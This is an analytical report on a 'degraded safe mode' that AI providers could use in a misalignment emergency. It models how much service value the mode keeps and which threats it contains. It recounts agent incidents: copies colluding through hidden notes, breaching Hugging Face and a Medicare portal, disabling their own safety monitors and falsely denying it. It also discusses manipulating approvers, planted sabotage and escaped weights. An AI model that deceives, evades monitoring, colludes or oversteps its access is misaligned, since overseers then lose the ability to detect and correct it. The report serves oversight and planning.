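People also hand over more of the work when they use an agent. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Without the agent, the writer could still get the post but would have to give more direction. In a typical coding session, people decide most of what to do and Claude decides most of how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns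 to expertise* (2026). A software team in a degraded safe mode would therefore have far less help carrying out its plans.

### A formula for retained value

A provider can combine these losses in one estimate. For each use $i$, let $s_i$ be its share of the total value of the service, $q_i$ the quality of the fallback model's work relative to the normal model's, and $a_i$ the fraction of the work that customers can still do under the mode's restrictions, including human approval. The retained value is

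$$R=\sum_i s_i\,q_i\,a_i$$

The shares add up to 1. A use worth 20% of the total contributes 9% (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) if the fallback does it 90% as well and half of it remains possible.

The first example is an ordinary chat service that falls back to a model about a year old. The shares of use come from OpenAI's 2025 study, and the last row covers all other uses. Treating shares of use as shares of value is an assumption.

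| Use | Share | Relative quality (assumed) | Still possible (assumed) | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 95% | 100% | 28% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 90% | 85% | 18% |
| Writing | 24% | 95% | 100% | 23% |
| Everything else | 23% | 80% | 75% | 14% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **83%** |

The model is less useful for seeking information because it can read only stored copies of web pages. "Everything else" includes programming and data analysis, which the model does less well when it can't run code. With a two-year-old fallback model, the qualities might be 80%, 70%, 85% and 50% (all assumed), and the service would keep about 67% of its useful capability.

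Consider a software firm run largely by agents, with a fallback model about six months old. Suppose agents do 90% of its AI work, and coding and system operations make up about three quarters of that, in line with OpenAI's figure for businesses. These shares measure activity, not value.

| Use | Share (assumed) | Relative quality (assumed) | Still possible (assumed) | Activity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
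| Coding by agents | 45% | 70% | 30% | 9% |
| System operations by agents | 22% | 80% | 15% | 3% |
| Other work by agents | 23% | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| Questions and answers | 10% | 95% | 100% | 10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **29%** |

The 30% figure for coding assumes that programmers ask the model for code and then run and test it themselves. System operations keep the least capability because they consist mostly of consequential actions, which people have to approve one at a time.

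The firm loses more from the restrictions than from the weaker model. If it switched to the weaker model but kept all its agents, it would retain 77% of its AI activity. If it kept the strong model but worked under the restrictions, it would retain only 36%. The chat service would retain about 90% under either change alone.

A provider that wants to help such a firm should therefore work on restoring agents safely before it looks for a slightly better fallback. If the provider let the fallback run code in a sandbox with no network, and this raised the share of coding that remains possible from 30% to 70% (also assumed), the firm would keep about 42% of its AI activity instead of 29%.

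### Lost activity and lost output

If the firm lost 71% of its AI activity, it would lose less than 71% of its output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside a person and those that work alone) made 180% more commits, or saved batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

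If the developers lost their tools and returned to their old pace, commits would fall 64% from 2.8 times the original level, and releases would fall 23% from 1.3 times.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it, and extra code is of little use until they do. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for both inputs (an assumption), shows the effect:

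$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $A$ is the amount of code, $H$ the human work on it and $Y$ the finished output, all relative to their levels before AI. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With 2.8 times as much code and the same human work, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%.

If the firm in the example had been producing 2.8 times as much code as before AI, and a degraded safe mode cut that to 29% of its recent level, it would still produce about 0.8 times as much as before AI. According to the formula, its output would fall to about 71% of its level just before the emergency. Output might fall less in a short emergency, because the firm's existing software would keep running and the firm could publish a delayed release the following week.

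Customers might lose even less. Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps in some of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

This evidence is limited mostly to public projects, not the software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The developers also knew how to do the work before they added AI, whereas a firm built around agents from the start may have no earlier way of working to return to.

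### Hospitals, fraud detection and cyberdefence

A service could keep 83% of its value on average and still fail the few customers who need it most. If a hospital's drug-dosing agent accounted for one in 100,000 of the service's requests, switching it off would not visibly change the average.

An average also doesn't show how a weaker model fails. A relative quality of 90% could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one answer in ten is useless. METR's tests suggest that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A fallback model could therefore calculate most patients' doses correctly but get one kind of case wrong every time. The hospital needs to know which kind before an emergency, so that a pharmacist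 can take over those cases.

Fraud detection is sensitive to small differences for another reason. In an invented example, a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The normal model catches 95% of the fraud and the fallback catches 90%. By the formula, the fallback keeps about 95% of the normal model's quality, but it misses 1,000 frauds a day instead of 500. Human approval would not help much, because staff can't check every card payment while the customer waits. The bank could use stricter fixed rules for a few days, but it would then refuse more honest payments.

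Restricting a model can harm cyberdefence, because defenders need the same skills as attackers to find security holes. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly stop long-running agents working on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

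How much the mode hurts defenders depends on what limits their work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* argues that the real bottleneck is acting on what AI finds, which means deciding which weaknesses are genuine, testing repairs and installing them quickly. A security team with a month's backlog of known weaknesses could lose its best detection tool for a week and hardly fall behind, but a team under attack through a newly discovered weakness could not wait that long. Its attackers could avoid the restrictions by using an open-weight model, even if it was some months behind the best.

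Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advised companies to decide which AI-dependent processes could use an approved alternative, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback for everything. They should first rank these processes by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on a particular model. Gartner recommended pausing work that could not tolerate lower quality, and noted that some processes would have to return to people instead of moving to a weaker model. This advice suits an office better than an intensive-care ward, where a pause may be the most dangerous option.

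A provider should therefore set a minimum for each essential service as well as estimating the average. For a hospital, the minimum might be that the fallback passes a set of dosing cases and that a pharmacist can take over within ten minutes. For a security team, it might be a limit on how long a serious weakness can go unexamined. If the mode can't meet a minimum, the provider and customer need another arrangement, such as a second supplier or trained staff on call.

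### Growing dependence on agents

A degraded safe mode preserves a smaller share of work when agents do more of it. In the two examples, the chat service kept 83% of its value, while the software firm kept only about 22% of its agents' work. The table applies those results to the agentic shares that Johnston and colleagues measured in June 2026. It relies on all the assumptions in the examples, and it shows activity rather than value because the shares are in tokens.

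| Users | Share of output from Codex | Activity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 16.5% | 72% |
| Organisations | 63.3% | 44% |
| OpenAI staff | 99.8% | 22% |

Organisations may be moving towards the last row. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Among OpenAI's business customers, users in legal roles grew 108-fold from February, though from a low base, while users in engineering roles grew fivefold.

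The tasks are getting longer too. Since the start of the year, the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. A fallback with GPT-5's time horizon of just over two hours would probably fail most such tasks, even with all its tools. An old model that was adequate when customers mainly asked questions may not be a useful fallback for agentic work, though it could still be the safest choice for answering questions.

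Anthropic is an example of heavy dependence on AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A company like this could not have people check all its agents' work without slowing the agents down. Junior technical jobs also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before, which could eventually leave it with fewer people able to take over routine work.

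Dependence on AI also weakens the reassurance from Demirer and colleagues, whose developers could presumably still write code at their old pace. A firm whose programmers are out of practice or have left might produce only half as much code in a degraded safe mode as it did before AI. In the simplified formula, its output would then fall to about 49% of its level just before the emergency, compared with 81% if its programmers could return to their old pace. Code would have become the bottleneck, so each further loss of code would cut output much more. Output would fall further if the people who normally review code had to write it or spend the day approving actions instead.

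A firm could find out how exposed it is by working under the mode's restrictions for a day and counting what it finishes. The trial would also replace most of the formula's assumed numbers with measured ones.

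## Which misalignment threats the mode contains

Customers who give up a large part of an AI service should get some protection in return, but how much depends on where the misaligned model runs and what it has already done. Restrictions on public products would not have stopped the best-known agent incidents of 2026, because those agents ran inside OpenAI's own systems.

### Four questions for each threat

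A provider can judge each threat by asking four questions:

1. Does the dangerous model sit behind the service being restricted? If it runs elsewhere, the provider's router, feature flags and approvers can't reach it.
2. Does the harm need a capability that the fallback model lacks? If so, switching models prevents the harm even if the fallback has inherited the same fault.
3. Must the harm pass through an action that a person has to approve? If so, somebody has a chance to stop it, though approvers miss a lot.
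4. Had the model done the damage before the mode began? If so, the mode can prevent more damage but can't undo what has happened.

The table assumes the provider restricts only its public products and withdraws the suspect model from them completely. A dash means the answer makes no difference.

| Threat | Behind the restricted service? | Needs a capability the fallback lacks? | Must pass an approved action? | Damage already done? | Verdict |
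|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned public model acting through users' tools | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, except through customers' own tools | Partly | Mostly contained |
| Coordinated action by many copies | Yes, if all use the public service | Often | Often, but small steps may not | Partly | Mostly contained if every copy stops |
| Model used only inside its developer | No | – | No | Often | Not contained |
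| Copied or escaped weights | No | – | No | Yes | Not contained |
| Open-weight models | No | – | No | – | Not contained |
| Sabotage planted in code or research | Yes, at first | – | No longer | Yes | Only new sabotage contained |
| Manipulation of approvers | Yes | Often | Yes, but the approver is the target | No | Partly contained |
| Slow loss of control through dependence | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Not contained |

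### Public models and groups of copies

The mode works best against a misaligned model that acts through tools the provider controls. Axios reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Both require network access, which the mode would mostly remove. If a connector had to stay on, either action would need approval because it would affect people outside the user's workspace.

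Some actions will finish before anyone restricts the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor runs alongside the task, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern. Stopping the request doesn't undo the action. The guide tells developers to keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Customers can start this review immediately if the provider sends them a list of the model's recent actions when the model enters the mode.

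Copies of one model may be more dangerous together than apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents on separate tasks, which were not supposed to communicate, began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. The first note appeared on 12 May. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, which erased the notes, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Blocking one channel was a poor way to contain them. Withdrawing the model would have been more reliable, if OpenAI had withdrawn it everywhere at once.

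Some copies refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. An approval system must therefore accept approvals only from its own records, never from text that an agent has read.

The incident also gives some support to a reasoning cap. OpenAI found that agents using very high reasoning effort were mainly responsible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that keep trying a problem they can't solve have more time to look for forbidden routes. A cap would have cut many of those attempts short, although OpenAI did not test this. Other agents could also have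 continued from the notes.

### Models inside their developers

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It ran without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and the incident did not affect customers' data or service. Suppose OpenAI had put every public product into a degraded safe mode on 10 July, when the agents began using other people's Hugging Face credentials. Customers would have lost much of their service, and the agents could have continued until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests.

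Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. But these agents were running in the research environment, so a change to the public API would not have affected them. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attacking infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI designed that measurement after the breach, so it may not predict other kinds of misbehaviour. The result still suggests that the research systems needed restrictions more urgently than the products did.

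A similar breach of an Australian government website occurred on 19 June. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that this agent also lacked the usual public safeguards. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

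OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. A safe mode started only after this discovery would have come too late, even if it covered OpenAI's research systems.

In October, agents weakened the monitoring that a provider would need to detect such cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents. One agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed its monitor while moving a program, so that the program would match the code it was copying, and then falsely told the user that it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

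OpenAI agents doing internal coding work turned off their own safety monitors, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It says it has no satisfying explanation, though the cause may be "benign" over-persistence. Restrictions on public products would have made no difference, because the work was internal. The motive matters less to an emergency plan than the result, because a provider may never enter safe mode if an agent has turned off the alert that should trigger it. Two people should have to approve any change that weakens a monitor, even in a company's own research.

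A developer can apply the same controls internally, as OpenAI did when it paused research after the Hugging Face breach. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company paused training again in September, after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Both measures targeted the place where the agents ran.

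If a developer moved its own agents to a fallback model, cut their network access and required human approval for consequential actions, the rating for internal models would change to "mostly contained". Researchers could still study the suspect model on isolated machines while the fallback did ordinary research and coding. Regulators who require a degraded safe mode should therefore make it cover internal use as well as products.

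### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider can't redirect a stolen or escaped model's requests to a fallback, because the copy runs on somebody else's machine. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn that small models may be only months from copying themselves between cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand TV boxes. In their simplified tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

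Nobody could switch such a model off from one central point. Zhou and Freeman expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. But if the number doubled every three days, 100 infected devices would become about 100,000 in a month. Device makers, internet providers and security teams would have to stop the spread. A degraded safe mode could help only indirectly, by weakening or cutting off any stronger model that the escaped one was calling through an API.

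People can also download powerful models legally. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a commercial model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Fable 5's score at its release in June. Anyone can now download a model with about the same general ability as the one the US government had Anthropic withdraw.

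The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested different models, so the two results don't prove that the gap has grown again.

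Estimates of how far open-weight models lag overall also vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained their open-weight models on the public questions or similar ones, which would inflate their scores on the public tests.

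The next table uses Raschka's three-month figure and Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity. It assumes that the fallback was the best commercial model when it came out.

| Age of fallback | General ability, compared with the best open-weight model | Cybersecurity ability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months behind | About level |
| 1 year | 9 months behind | 5 to 6 months behind |
| 2 years | 21 months behind | 17 to 18 months behind |

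A very old fallback model offers much less protection against misuse because a determined attacker can use a better one elsewhere. It still takes strong tools away from people who lack the hardware or skill to run their own model, but they may be able to rent an open-weight model from another company.

The objection is weaker when the threat is misalignment, because the provider then wants to cut off a particular model's access to its customers' email, payments and code. A stranger who runs a similar model at home doesn't gain access to a hospital's bank account. Switching to an old fallback model can therefore be worthwhile even if it is weaker than anything the public can download.

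The mode leaves customers at a disadvantage against attackers with newer open-weight models. Some customers will want to run such a model themselves, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This could be sensible for a skilled security team. But a customer might also move an ordinary office agent to an open-weight model just to escape the approval rules. The original provider could no longer monitor the agent, and users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards, as AISI points out.

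### Sabotage that is already in place

Replacing a model does not change the code it has already written. Suppose a misaligned model made 30,000 changes to customers' software over three months and hid a security hole in one out of every 1,000. The 30 holes would remain after the provider withdrew the model. At ten minutes per change, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, and reviewers who caught 70% of the holes would still miss nine.

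Customers can make this manageable by recording which model wrote each change. They could then start by checking the code that handles logins, payments and access rights, and replace anything important that nobody can understand. An older model with no link to the suspect model could help sort the changes, even if it misses some flaws. But it shouldn't be allowed to declare the code safe, because a stronger model may have hidden a flaw that the older one can't recognise.

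Sabotaged research may be harder to repair. If the suspect model helped to design a safety test, every model that passed the test may need to be tested again. If it helped to prepare training data, the next model could have the fault before it is released. Developers should stop using such results until people have repeated the important ones without the suspect model. A degraded safe mode gives them time to do this but doesn't repair the research itself.

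### Approvers as targets

A misaligned model has a reason to mislead the people who approve its actions. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a dangerous command even though the software made no special effort to deceive them. A model that invented a deadline or hid a risk in a long explanation might get approval even more often.

Withdrawing the suspect model removes the most obvious source of this pressure, because the fallback then writes the requests. A provider that leaves the suspect model running and relies on sign-off alone gets much less protection. Approvers should also stop using the suspect model for advice elsewhere, because an honest summary on the approval screen helps little if the approver has just asked the suspect model in another window whether the payment looks normal.

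Safe mode only partly contains the threat of a model deceiving its human approver, because the approver may have formed a false belief before the emergency. For example, the model might have spent months describing a fraudulent supplier as reliable. The approver can correct that belief by checking evidence that didn't come from the model, but an old invoice the model prepared would contain the same deception.

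### Slow loss of control

People could also lose control without any single harmful action. A company might let agents choose its suppliers, then negotiate the contracts, then decide which problems its managers hear about. Each step could save money and work well, so an approver would have no obvious reason to reject it. After several years, the managers might still have the right to overrule the agents but lack the knowledge to do so.

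Even a provider with excellent emergency rules might never trigger the mode if its monitors gradually stopped showing what its models were doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews and a review of research, identifies more than 20 ways in which current oversight could weaken. It warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

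Regular rehearsals would help reveal this dependence, especially if managers had to make decisions without the agents' summaries. But a mode that is written down but never rehearsed could make the dependence worse. A company might hand over more of its work because it believed it could always go back, without checking whether anyone still knew how.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a return to an older model in one of its two endings. In this "slowdown" ending, a company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced model, Agent-4, is misaligned. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 exchange information, so the copies have to send messages in English, which people can read. After investigators catch the model lying, OpenBrain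 shuts it down and goes back to Agent-3.

In the scenario, Agent-4 works only inside OpenBrain, so restrictions on public products would not have affected it. OpenBrain succeeds because it restricts its own research. To guard against planted sabotage, it also treats every system Agent-4 helped design or align as potentially compromised. It then builds new models whose written reasoning people can follow, and only later lets them become more capable than Agent-4.

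The sequence is a reasonable plan, but several of its steps are easier in the story than they might be in practice. Investigators get clear evidence before Agent-4 escapes or takes control, and Agent-3 turns out to be safe enough to use. An older model may behave worse than the one it replaces. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching back from Astra to Sol could have roughly doubled the rate of visible misbehaviour. The switch might still be right if investigators had found that Astra was deceiving them, because a low rate of flags is poor evidence that a model is safe if it can avoid being flagged.

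Competition is another difficulty. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only months behind, and in the story the US government helps by moving other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. A real company that returned to a model from six months ago could fall behind models that anyone can download, and the competitive pressure would grow with every week of the investigation. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they don't recommend everything in this ending and that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. The ending is useful for finding steps a plan might need, but it isn't evidence that those steps would work.

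### The case for full shutdown

Some critics think anything short of a shutdown is too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a pause was not enough and that governments should end large training runs worldwide. In August 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop companies from creating superhuman autonomous systems.

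Applied to a degraded safe mode, the argument is that the provider can't prove that the fallback is free of the fault or that its approvers will notice an attack, and a very capable model could exploit any single gap the provider missed. The mode might also reassure people into continuing to build stronger models. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing a model's internal deployment to add safeguards, but objected that reducing practical incidents would not fix a model that gets round its restrictions whenever it can.

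The reply depends on what "full shutdown" means. If it means switching off a company's public services, it has most of the same gaps as the mode. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches, and it can't recall open-weight models or repair sabotaged code. Its main extra benefit is that it leaves no fallback model running that could do harm. If it means stopping every use of the suspect model, including inside the company, a provider can do that while an older model continues to serve customers, and should do so in a serious misalignment emergency.

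A worldwide halt to development would go much further than a degraded safe mode, since it could prevent more dangerous models from being built. Yudkowsky and Aguirre may be right that the world needs a halt. But no company can order one in the first hours of an emergency, and a hospital would still need to know which systems it could use that night. A degraded safe mode doesn't settle whether governments should stop development.

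A provider may also restrict a service sooner than it would shut it down. Suppose harm builds up at a steady rate, the provider hesitates for 2 hours before entering the mode but for 24 before a shutdown, and the mode prevents 90% of the harm. If $T$ is the number of hours since the first warning, the two choices lead to equal harm when

$$2+0.1(T-2)=24$$

This gives 222 hours, or just over nine days. The mode allows less harm than the late shutdown only if investigators solve the problem within that time. These numbers are invented, but based on this comparison, it seems sensible for the provider to enter the mode early and shut down if the investigation takes too long.

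The calculation doesn't hold for a model that is searching for the remaining gaps, because the mode might then prevent much less than 90% of the harm. An immediate shutdown is also better if the fallback shows the same fault, or if the suspect model may have tampered with the controls. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If a model had similar access to the router or the flag store, operators could see a restricted service on their screens while the model kept running. They would have to disconnect the machines and rebuild the controls before they could trust even the fallback.
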